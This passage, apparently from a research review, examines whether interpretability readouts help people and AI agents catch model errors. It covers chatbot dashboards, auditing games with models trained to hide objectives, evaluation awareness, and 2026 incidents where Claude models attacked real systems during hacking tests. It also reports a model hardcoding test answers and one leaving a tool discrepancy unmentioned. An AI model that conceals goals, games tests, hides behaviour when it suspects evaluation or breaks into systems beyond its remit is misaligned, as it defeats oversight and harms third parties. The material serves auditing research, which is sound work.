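| 1 | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| 2, with a shortcut mostly removed | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3, with a shortcut mostly removed | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The shortcut sometimes let people choose correctly without seeing what the images had in common. If all the inactive images showed monkeys, people could pick the picture without a monkey. In the later experiments, the researchers chose inactive images with subjects similar to those in the active ones. The advantage of the dictionary patterns on ResNet50 then grew from about 5 points to 9, which suggests that the shortcut had hidden part of the advantage. The researchers think some trials still allowed the shortcut.

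Dictionary patterns therefore seem easier to recognise than neurons, at least in these two networks, though people did fairly well with neurons too. For each neuron, the researchers extracted ten patterns from its 300 most activating images and kept the one that was most often the strongest. This may have contributed to the result by favouring common patterns, which are probably easy to recognise. All the images that illustrated a unit came from the 150 that activated it most, so the results show little about weaker activations.

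Colin, Oliver and Serre ran a related test on actual SAE features from six networks in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026). They showed 228 people what a feature responds to and asked them to click where it would be active in a new image. Average scores for the networks ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. The features of the most accurate network were the hardest to locate, though six networks are too few to establish a trend.

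In both studies, people learned what a unit responds to, but nobody asked them whether the network had identified an image correctly. Someone could recognise that a unit responds to fish scales and still not know whether its activity on a picture of a roof meant the network had mistaken the roof for a fish.

### Why "Chicago" might signal a fake review

A person can also recognise a cue immediately without knowing what it means. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) studies a simple classifier that separates genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. The classifier associates the word "Chicago" with fake reviews, which makes little sense at first because all the hotels are there.

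The researchers gave language models a list of 30 such words and asked what writing habits might explain them. The models' suggested explanation for "Chicago" was that fake reviews tend to name brands and places prominently. In a laboratory study, eight people judged reviews while seeing the classifier's verdict. In one phase, they saw only the highlighted words, and in the other, each word came with a description of the pattern behind it.

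With the words alone, all eight people were confused and made up their own reasons for the words. These reasons were often wrong and differed from person to person. With the descriptions, all eight began to think about patterns of writing instead of single words. Seven accepted the descriptions that fitted their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected others. If people respond to readouts the same way, a bare list of words such as the Jacobian lens produces might lead overseers to invent explanations. A written description would at least give them a claim they could dispute.

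However, a description that is easier to understand may still be false. Qu and colleagues tested their descriptions by giving all of them together to four language models, whose accuracy at spotting fakes rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. This suggests that some descriptions capture real patterns, but it does not show which ones do, or whether the classifier relies on them. The way people chose between the descriptions is also a concern, because someone who accepts only those that match their existing beliefs may reject the one that would have revealed a mistake.

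The interviews with eight people show how they reasoned but don't measure how often they were right. An earlier experiment by the same team measured the performance of 220 people. Those who had seen the descriptions were significantly better at spotting fake reviews without the classifier's help than those who had seen only the words. They had learned something about fake reviews, which is useful but different from noticing when the classifier is wrong.

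## Experiments that showed people a chatbot's internal state

A team at Harvard University and another at the MIT Media Lab have shown people readouts of a chatbot's activations while they used it. The Harvard display shows the chatbot's internal model of its user, which is one kind of context it can misread. The MIT displays show how the chatbot is likely to behave, for example how empathetic or flattering it is. Both teams used directions they had chosen in advance, not sparse features, so neither tested whether a readout can reveal a misreading that nobody thought to look for.

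### The chatbot's picture of its user

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard called TalkTuner for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. It sits beside the conversation and shows the chatbot's apparent estimate of the user's age group, gender, education and social class, each with a percentage. A user who disagrees can click an arrow to set an estimate to 0% or 100% and have the chatbot answer again. Other researchers had proposed such dashboards but had not tested how people would react to them.

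The estimates come from linear probes. The researchers found no suitable collection of conversations with users whose characteristics were known, so to train the probes they generated 13,900 conversations in which language models played the users. On generated conversations held out of training, the best probes were right 94% of the time for gender, 96% for education, 97% for social class and 98% for age. The gender probe was 85% accurate on comments by 3,044 real Reddit users, with men and women weighted equally.

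The researchers then recruited 19 people, who asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each person used a plain chat window, the dashboard without controls and the dashboard with controls. After six turns of conversation, the displayed age, gender and education matched participants' own reports 78% of the time. The researchers did not ask about social class.

The participants were so alike that a dashboard always displaying "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time, more often than the 78% achieved. All 19 had degrees, 11 were women, and probably all were adults under 65.

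The figure also combines two kinds of dashboard error: cases where the chatbot misread the user and cases where the probe misread the chatbot. An overseer wants to catch the first kind, while the second is a false alarm. One participant, a man who had not mentioned his gender, saw that the dashboard classified him as a woman. The chatbot was recommending dresses, so the mistake was apparently the chatbot's rather than the probe's. Chen and colleagues observed several such cases but do not report how often the chatbot's answers contradicted the dashboard.

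Over whole conversations, the dashboard was right less often for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). After one woman told the chatbot she owned no dresses, the dashboard showed her as a man with little schooling. It showed two other women as men after one asked for camping ideas and the other mentioned enjoying outdoor activities. Users can recognise such mistakes immediately, but an overseer checking other people's conversations often could not.

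Correcting the estimates could change the answers considerably. When the researchers set the user's social class to low, the chatbot stopped offering a traveller from Los Angeles direct flights to Hawaii. Participants found similar effects. The man who had been offered dresses asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his social class to low, and got an 8-day trip. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Nearly half of the 19 participants noticed biased answers.

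Users made many of these discoveries with the controls, so the discoveries are weak evidence of what people would notice from the display alone. The controls also change different directions from the ones the dashboard reads, because Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes that changed the answers more reliably. If a click shortens the trip, the user learns that the chatbot can treat poorer people differently, but not that the displayed estimate had shaped the first answer.

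Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it described them correctly. That makes sense for advice about clothes, but a chatbot can describe its user correctly and still give wrong information about flights. Trust fell when people saw stereotyping. A woman who got better answers when the chatbot treated her as a man said "it felt like there was an extra filter over it". Participants still strongly wanted to see the estimates in future (an average rating of 6.1 out of 7), though five were uncomfortable being assessed this way.

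The researchers recorded what participants noticed and felt, but did not count the wrong answers they caught or missed. The study therefore shows that a person can use a readout to recognise a misreading, but not that people catch more misreadings with one. The man in the outfit task, for example, could have noticed the problem from the dresses even without the readout.

### A chart that improved trust but not predictions

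The MIT team first tested a fixed chart (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025, *Neural Transparency*). Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support, then talked to it for up to ten minutes. About half saw the chart, which was circular and showed eight pairs of opposite traits, such as sycophantic and honest. Its scores came from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at the end of the instructions. The others saw only definitions of the traits.

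Before seeing any scores, participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated.

The chart made no measurable difference to how often people revised their instructions, what their final chatbots were like, or how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour, although there seemed to be plenty of room for it to help. People still rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, and those who had it reported more trust in their chatbot at the end than those without it (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7).

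If that difference is real, it is worrying, because the chart raised trust without helping people predict what the chatbot would do. But the evidence for it is weak. The group with the chart already had slightly more trust at the start, and the change in trust from start to finish did not differ significantly between the groups.

Some of the scores were also unreliable. The researchers had a language model write instructions that called for each trait at five strengths, then checked how closely the scores tracked the intended strength. The intended strength explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that the chatbot was not prioritizing them, and then received false information. An overseer would want this kind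 of warning, but it is a single case, and it depended on some of the least reliable scores.

### A display that follows the conversation

A chart computed from the instructions cannot show changes that happen during the conversation. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), by the same team, randomly assigned 246 people to no display (81 people), a fixed chart (85) or a chart that updated after every message (80). The updating version also flagged whichever trait had just changed most and had a panel that traced one trait through the conversation.

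This time the chatbot ran on the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the team measured six traits: empathy, toxicity, romantic tone, sycophancy, sophistication and how robotic the chatbot was. They computed difference-in-means scores at the last token of the user's message, so the scores were available before the chatbot replied.

Everyone took part in two sessions and saw no display in the first. In each session, participants read the chatbot's instructions and used six scales from −10 to +10 to rate how they expected it to behave. They then chatted with it for ten minutes about anything they liked and rated how it had behaved. Each person chatted with a helpful assistant in one session and an outspoken, role-playing character in the other.

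The researchers measured each person's error as the typical distance between their six ratings and the chatbot's six scores, with both rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The main test compared the final ratings with the average scores over the conversation. In the first session, errors were typically 0.6 to 0.7, roughly a third of the scale. Talking to the chatbot did not make people's ratings more accurate. With the helpful assistant, for example, the average error was 0.57 before the chat and 0.63 after.

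In the second session, people with either display had smaller errors than people without one. Their average error was lower by 0.36 of the typical spread between people (d = −0.36). If errors follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. Errors were also smaller with the updating display than with the fixed one (d = −0.32). Together, these figures imply effects of very roughly −0.2 for the fixed display and −0.5 for the updating one, compared with no display. The displays helped mostly with the role-playing chatbot, whose behaviour was harder to judge.

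These results depend heavily on what the scores measure. To validate the scores, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 sets of instructions for each trait, at ten levels of strength. The intended level explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores for every trait. Three people also rated the strength of 60 of the instructions, and their ratings were on average within one point of the intended level on a ten-point scale.

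Both checks concern what the instructions ask for, and neither compares the scores with people's judgments of the chatbot's replies in ordinary conversation. In simulated conversations with the helpful assistant, messages written to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, but those written to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06.

The experiment showed some people the scores, then judged everyone's accuracy by how close their ratings came to those same scores. Karny and colleagues argue that people could not simply copy the scores, because they had to judge the whole conversation and not a single turn. But someone who watched the display update and remembered roughly where each trait had been could do well without understanding the replies any better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can read and remember such a display,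 but much weaker evidence that it makes them better judges of a chatbot.

One participant, for example, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. They looked at the updating display but chose to judge from the text, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score had been negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, so the researchers counted the rating as a large error. But they also say the replies read as supportive. The participant may have described the chatbot's behaviour correctly, in which case the score was wrong.

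Another participant, who had the fixed chart, asked about saving for retirement, and the empathy score dropped to −0.65. Plain financial advice isn't necessarily cold, so the score may partly reflect whether a topic calls for empathy. But this participant's own impression matched the score. They found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring", and they judged this from the replies, because the fixed chart still showed mild empathy.

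The experiment also measured confidence. People without a display rated their ability to predict the chatbot's behaviour 0.41 points higher at the end than at the start, on a seven-point scale, although they had become no more accurate. People with a display showed no such increase. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays temper overconfidence. That may be right, but the increase was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the paper does not report a direct test of whether the groups changed by different amounts. Trust also rose among people without a display, whereas in the earlier experiment people with the chart ended up with more trust. The effect of such displays on trust is therefore unclear.

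Karny and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They did not register their hypotheses in advance, tested only one model, and relied on language models to write the instructions and check the traits. Two ten-minute chats are also short compared with the days or weeks over which people can become dependent on a companion chatbot.

A more basic limit is that the six traits describe the chatbot's manner, which can stay the same when it misreads a request. It could be friendly, honest and respectful while wrongly telling the committee that the chair wants to postpone the budget.

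### Would a summary of the text work as well?

Both teams compared giving people a readout with giving them no information about the chatbot's state. People might do just as well with a summary by another model that had read only the conversation. Such a summary would be cheaper and would work with commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see.

Karny and colleagues say they chose not to classify the text because a model's internal state might favor flattering the user over accuracy without the flattery being visible in its reply. If so, activations would reveal something that no summary of the text could. Only a comparison with a text-based display could test this prediction.

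Some figures that Chen and colleagues published for other purposes give an idea of how strong a text-based display could be. They had GPT-4 read the invented conversations to check that each user came across as intended. They also tried asking the chatbot itself about the user, and starting its answer for it with words such as "I think the gender of this user is". The table shows how often each method gave the characteristic that the researchers had assigned:

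| Method | Age | Gender | Education | Social class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the chatbot in a user message | 48% | 10% | 60% | 41% |
| Starting the chatbot's answer for it | 60% | 86% | 45% | 77% |
| GPT-4 reading the conversation | 88% | 93% | Not reported | 95% |
| Probes on the chatbot's activations | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |

The probes did far better than asking the chatbot, which refused to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations. But for gender and social class, GPT-4 came within two percentage points of the probes by reading the conversations, without any training on them. This comparison is rough because GPT-4 read all the conversations, while the probe figures come only from the fifth held out of training. For education, GPT-4 could not reach a firm conclusion unless the user mentioned it, so the probes may have an advantage there.

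All these figures measure how well a method identifies the user. An overseer needs to know what the chatbot has inferred about the user, which may be wrong. When the chatbot misidentified a man as a woman, it recommended dresses, so a summary of its reply would have revealed the mistake, but a summary of his messages would not. The false answer about flights to Hawaii gives no such clue to what the chatbot inferred. If reading activations has an advantage over reading text, it should appear in cases like the Hawaii one.

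As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared the two kinds of display with people. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the text-based kind. Its display shows which of a company's documents a chatbot has retrieved, grouped by topic, and lets users open them. Fourteen people used it to answer questions about an invented company, such as "Who is Liam Johnson?" The chatbot consistently treated different employees with the same name as one person, and 10 of the 14 participants noticed this by looking at the files.

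That is a real misreading of context, and people caught it without seeing any activations. But everyone used the plain chatbot before the display, and the researchers do not report how many noticed the error without the display. The method also works only when the misreading is visible in the source documents.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), an older experiment, did compare a signal from the model itself with one from outside it. Thirty programmers worked with an AI system that suggested code under three conditions: highlights on the tokens to which the system had given the lowest probability, highlights on the tokens that a separate model expected programmers to edit, and no highlights. People finished faster and made more targeted edits with the separate model's highlights. The system's own uncertainty was therefore less useful to them than the predicted edits, although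 output probabilities reveal much less about a model than activations do.

Showing people a model's uncertainty can make them less careful. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often. It concluded that such marks can increase acceptance without helping people detect errors. Marking uncertainty about how items relate to one another led people to follow fewer links and do fewer web searches. A readout of a model's internal state could also make people less careful if they consult it instead of checking the answer.

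It is also uncertain how well people without training can use more detailed readouts. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) let non-experts see the words closest to a model's state at each layer and move activations from one prompt to another. A study of 61 people compared it with an established teaching tool and was inconclusive about which group learned more. People explored more freely with PatchLens, and 21 of 32 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 who used the other tool. The study did not test whether people could catch errors.

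An experiment that could separate the value of activations from the value of any summary would start with requests whose senders have said what they meant. The chatbot would misread a small share of them, and participants would have to pick out the misread ones. Everyone would see the request, the answer and any written reasoning. The researchers would randomly assign people to one of four groups:

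| Group | Extra sentence beside each answer | What the group tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | How many misreadings people catch unaided |
| 2 | A restatement of the request | Whether a reminder to reread the request is enough |
| 3 | Another model's account, from the text alone, of how the chatbot took the request | The value of a text-based summary |
| 4 | An account of how the chatbot took the request, from its activations | What activations add, by comparison with group 3 |

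The second group is included because a simple message about the odd layout helped people in the apartment experiments. The sentences would need to be similar in length and style, so that any difference between groups three and four would come from the content of the sentences. The researchers would record misreadings caught, false alarms and time spent. They would judge every answer by what the sender meant, not by the activations, to avoid the answer-key problem in the 246-person experiment.

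The requests should include some misreadings that show in the answer, like the dresses, and some that don't, like the missing flights. Activations might help people notice only the second kind, and averaging the results for both could hide that benefit.

Such an experiment would also have to be larger than the existing ones. If groups three and four differed as much as the groups with updating and fixed displays did (d = 0.32), the researchers would need about 150 people per group, or about 600 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

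## Audits in which specialists used internal readouts

Unlike ordinary users of a chatbot display, specialists can spend hours on one model, rerun a request with a single word changed, and check a readout against a second method. If readouts help anyone catch errors, they should help specialists. In audits, specialists usually look for a fault that affects many conversations, such as a bias or a hidden goal, rather than one misread email. But audits allow a direct comparison of what an investigator finds with and without readouts. In most recent comparisons, the investigator is an AI agent, a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools, so the results may not apply to people.

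### Taking gender out of a job classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example with a human investigator. The researchers trained a classifier on activations from the tiny model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could score perfectly by learning gender alone. When tested on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

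The researchers' method, SHIFT, first identified the 67 SAE features that most influenced the classifier's answers. For each one, a person read the passages that activated it most, looked at which words became more or less likely when it was removed, and decided whether it was relevant to the job. The person judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women, and the researchers switched off all 55.

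| Classifier | Correct profession | Answers matching gender | Correct profession in the worst of the four groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it about half the time, so the repair removed nearly all of the bias. The person's judgement also worked as well as using the balanced biographies to choose which features to remove. Removing the 55 features those biographies identified as most responsible for gender gave the same 88.5% accuracy overall and only 62.9% in the worst group. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) later repeated the procedure with SAEs specialised for a particular subject and reported a further 1.7% gain in accuracy on professions.

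This is good evidence that a person can use feature descriptions to repair a model. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions help people notice a fault, because the researchers had built in the bias themselves and no comparison group looked for it without SAEs. Anyone who read a few dozen of the training biographies would probably have seen that all the nurses were women. The features did let the researchers remove the bias without collecting biographies of male nurses.

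The judgements were also unusually easy, because language about women is plainly irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. If a model misread a tenant's lease, the active features might all be relevant, and the error might be in how the model combined them.

### A hidden objective and the documents behind it

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams of human researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model's training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases and to conceal this. To win, a team had to find the objective that connected the model's odd behaviors.

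*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Four results are too few to show how much any one tool contributed, and the same people cannot play again once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, therefore had AI agents replay the game many times. A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so both rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

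Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. But the two overlapped. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful SAE may have been a complicated way to search for those documents. If so, it added little beyond an ordinary search and would be much less useful for a fault that didn't come from such documents.

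To try to avoid this problem in its own version of the game, Anthropic trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general text without the Oxford documents. The investigator was again an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use different combinations of tools. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the NLA found the hidden objective 12–15% of the time. Agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

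In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and ran the NLA on the model's response. In some of the resulting descriptions, the habit of adding chocolate appeared as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual habits, including this one, but none for the idea that linked them.

This is the clearest case so far of a readout helping an investigator find something that conversation alone rarely revealed. Agents with the NLA were better at connecting the odd habits to a common cause, though they did not find significantly more of the habits than agents without it.

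The choice of layer mattered a great deal. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from internals that the earlier rules had undervalued. That seems fair, but the new clause, the different agent and the different setup all make the result harder to compare with the 13% from 2025.

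When the agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the Oxford documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. They did worse when they could search all the training data. They seemed to assume that the fault came from the later stages and mostly looked there, and the NLA helped in this case. A company auditing its own model has the training data, so the value of a readout depends partly on whether the auditors know where in that data to look.

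### Comparing tools on 56 models

A test on one model with one hidden objective can happen to favour a particular tool. Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools more broadly, using versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one of each pair was trained more strongly not to admit it. According to their summary, the stronger training reduced how often models that had learned from documents confessed, from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

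The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The internal tools were SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens (which turns activations from partway through the model directly into likely next words) and two kinds of steering. On the 14 easiest models, agents with an internal tool succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, while agents limited to conversation succeeded 40.2% of the time. On the 28 models with stronger training against confessing, agents with an internal tool did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents with no extra tool.

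These averages slightly understate how well readouts performed because they include steering, which changes activations instead of reading them. Steering towards honesty was especially harmful because it made models falsely report faults, which the agents wasted time investigating. Activation oracles did better, beating conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the easiest group. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit in any group.

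In the most successful tool, which used no internals, a helper model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them as plain text, and the agent read the results. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from the models that had learned from documents, the kind of text this tool produces. When agents had to write the openings themselves, they did no better than with conversation, partly because two-thirds of them never used the tool. On the hardest models, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

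Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at why tools that reveal relevant evidence often fail to help. SAE features did help in one case, where a model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. Agents using conversation alone discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. Agents with an SAE saw features about AI governance, asked the model about policy, and discovered it in 8 of 16. Agents succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two text-only tools. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE gave agents a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating.

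An overseer could fail in the same way. In the tenant's case, a feature for lease amendments would help only if it led the overseer to ask whether the model had applied the amendment.

The study may also understate how much readouts can help with a single conversation, because its SAE, logit lens and oracle tools reported activations from 50 general prompts that the researchers had chosen. A behaviour that depends on context might not affect those activations. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped agents discover this. In the NLA version of the auditing game, agents could read the activations from their own conversations, which is closer to what an overseer would do.

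### Would people do better than agents?

AI agents can repeat an audit hundreds of times, but Bricken and colleagues warn that they are an imperfect substitute for people. Their agents sometimes lost track of what they had learned during a long investigation, which a human would be less likely to do. A person might also have recognised the programming clue. But an agent can read thousands of NLA descriptions without getting tired, so a tool that helps an agent could overwhelm a person.

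There is little direct evidence about people. In a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), probes gave a human team a useful warning about one model but also false alarms. In *Pre-deployment Auditing Can Catch an Overt Saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent had more success, identifying all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagging neither of two harmless ones. The three saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which made them easier to catch than the models in the other games.

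Anthropic's researchers also used NLAs when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although it had instructions to report results accurately.

The model answered 491 even though the tool had returned a different result, which looks like deception, or perhaps like a failure to read the tool's output. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the sum and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model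 gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

The second part is less certain, because an NLA can leave out something the model represents. But an overseer who read only the description at the answer token might have concluded that the model was lying. An automated audit of the model's behaviour had already found the problem before the researchers used the readout.

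### When a model suspects a test

The same NLA showed signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, though the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems used to measure coding ability, and under 1% in ordinary Claude.ai conversations that users had agreed to share.

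To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activations there. A grading model then checked whether each description referred to a test, and one that did was enough to flag the whole transcript.

That rule makes the method sensitive to small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 description in 100, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 40% of transcripts that contained no real sign. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%, which is not enough to rule out this problem. The low figure for ordinary conversations is much better evidence against it, because frequent random errors would have raised that figure too. In a second comparison, with coding sessions inside Anthropic, the method flagged 2 of 50. Both were about designing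 tests, so the descriptions may have reflected the topic rather than a belief about the situation.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that should affect such a belief, and looked at whether the NLA's signs changed with them. They made three comparisons:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. Signs of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.
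- They steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction for being tested. The signs became more common in one case and less common in the other on all six evaluations they tried.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. Signs of awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

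Each comparison has a weakness. Test questions have recognizable wording, so an NLA that partly reconstructs the text could mention an exam even if the model has drawn no conclusion about its situation. The grader counted a description of "MMLU-style question conventions" as a sign of awareness, although a student might paste in such a question for help. Comparing the original prompts with rewritten ones has the same problem, because rewriting removes some of this wording. Steering does not depend on the prompt's wording, but it adds the direction for being tested to the activations that the NLA reads. It shows that the NLA can report this information when it is present, but is weaker evidence of how often it is present naturally.

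Together they are reasonable evidence that the NLA detects something related to suspecting a test, but they don't show how often the model suspects one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the percentages are useful only for comparing conditions. On a blackmail test, the NLA method flagged fewer transcripts than reading what the model wrote, because the 50 randomly chosen tokens often missed the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion.

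The researchers also did not compare the readout with a simpler method, such as showing the model its transcript and asking whether it came from an evaluation. They argue that the answer could be dishonest or based on clues the model had missed the first time. Both are good reasons to use a readout from the time of the response, but a comparison would show how much these problems affect the results. The researchers accept that a linear probe might also work.

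The model was usually right to suspect a test. Every SWE-bench transcript was one, so a model that recognised this had understood its context. If anything, it might have missed this in the 74% of transcripts that showed no signs of suspicion. Safety researchers also care about the suspicion because it can hide misbehaviour, as it did in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In real use, the belief would be false, so the same readout would indicate a misreading. An overseer therefore has to know whether the situation is real. A company usually knows this about its own traffic, but most alarms could still be false if such mistakes are rare, as in the earlier example of 10,000 requests. The reverse comparison is even harder when the people running a test are wrong about what is real, as they were in the 2026 incidents with Claude.

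### Tools built for analysts

Most specialists don't have an NLA for the model they are checking, but public SAEs are common, and several groups have built displays to make them easier to explore. A good display might help an investigator find a relevant feature and work out what to do with it.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool designed for people who already have texts labeled with the right answers. It ranks features by how often the model is wrong when they are active. For example, in a model that sorts news articles by topic, an analyst can ask for the features that most often accompany science stories misclassified as business. The analyst doesn't have to guess in advance what the model gets wrong. A high ranking can mislead, because a feature active in only two articles, both misclassified, has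 an error rate of 100%. SAEfarer therefore also displays how often each feature is active.

Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or related topics each used SAEfarer for 30 minutes. They gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as good, and found the rankings helpful. The researchers did not count how many of the model's faults the students identified, nor did they compare SAEfarer with a plain list of misclassified articles.

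In *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the analyst instead starts by typing in a concept. The system finds SAE features whose labels match it, shows the passages that activate them, and lets the analyst strengthen or suppress the features. Like a probe, it depends on someone having thought of the right concept, but it can expose a bad label. In one demonstration, an expert looked up a feature labeled as referring to plants and found that it was also strongly active on a passage where "plant" meant a factory.

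Twelve computer science students tested ConceptViz. They first looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explored a topic of their own. They rated the tool's usefulness and ease of use on ten questions, and the average for each was between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. Li and colleagues report these ratings and the students' comments, but not how often the students chose the right feature. None of the tasks involved finding an error made by the model.

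High ratings are weak evidence that analysts would catch more errors, since people also liked the chatbot chart that had no measurable effect on their predictions. The comments on SAEfarer are more informative. Some students found features with high error rates but saw only a few words around each active token, so they couldn't tell whether the model had misread the article or the answer key was wrong. They asked to see the whole text.

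## Real incidents in which models took the internet for a simulation

In four incidents in 2026, people testing Claude models told them they had no internet access, not knowing that a faulty setup had left a connection open. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise and broke into them. Anthropic later used internal readouts, among other methods, to find out how the models had understood their situation.

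All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag challenges, a standard test of hacking ability. The model gets a fictional story and a target machine, and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions did not say which systems were off limits. In July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found the first three incidents (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Until then, neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known about the open internet connection.

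In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the library removed it about an hour later, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In the second, an internal research model lost contact with its target when the target machine shut down on schedule. The model went looking for it and broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to other organisations. In the third, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. The company had nearly the same name as the model's fictional target. In the fourth, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work. It went on to attack someone else's machine, and it tried to give up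 seven more times during the run.

### A claim about belief, and its withdrawal

According to Anthropic's July report, the attacks happened because the models had read that there was no internet and so wrongly believed that whatever they found was part of the simulation. The report called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It also noted that the newest of the three models, the research model, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

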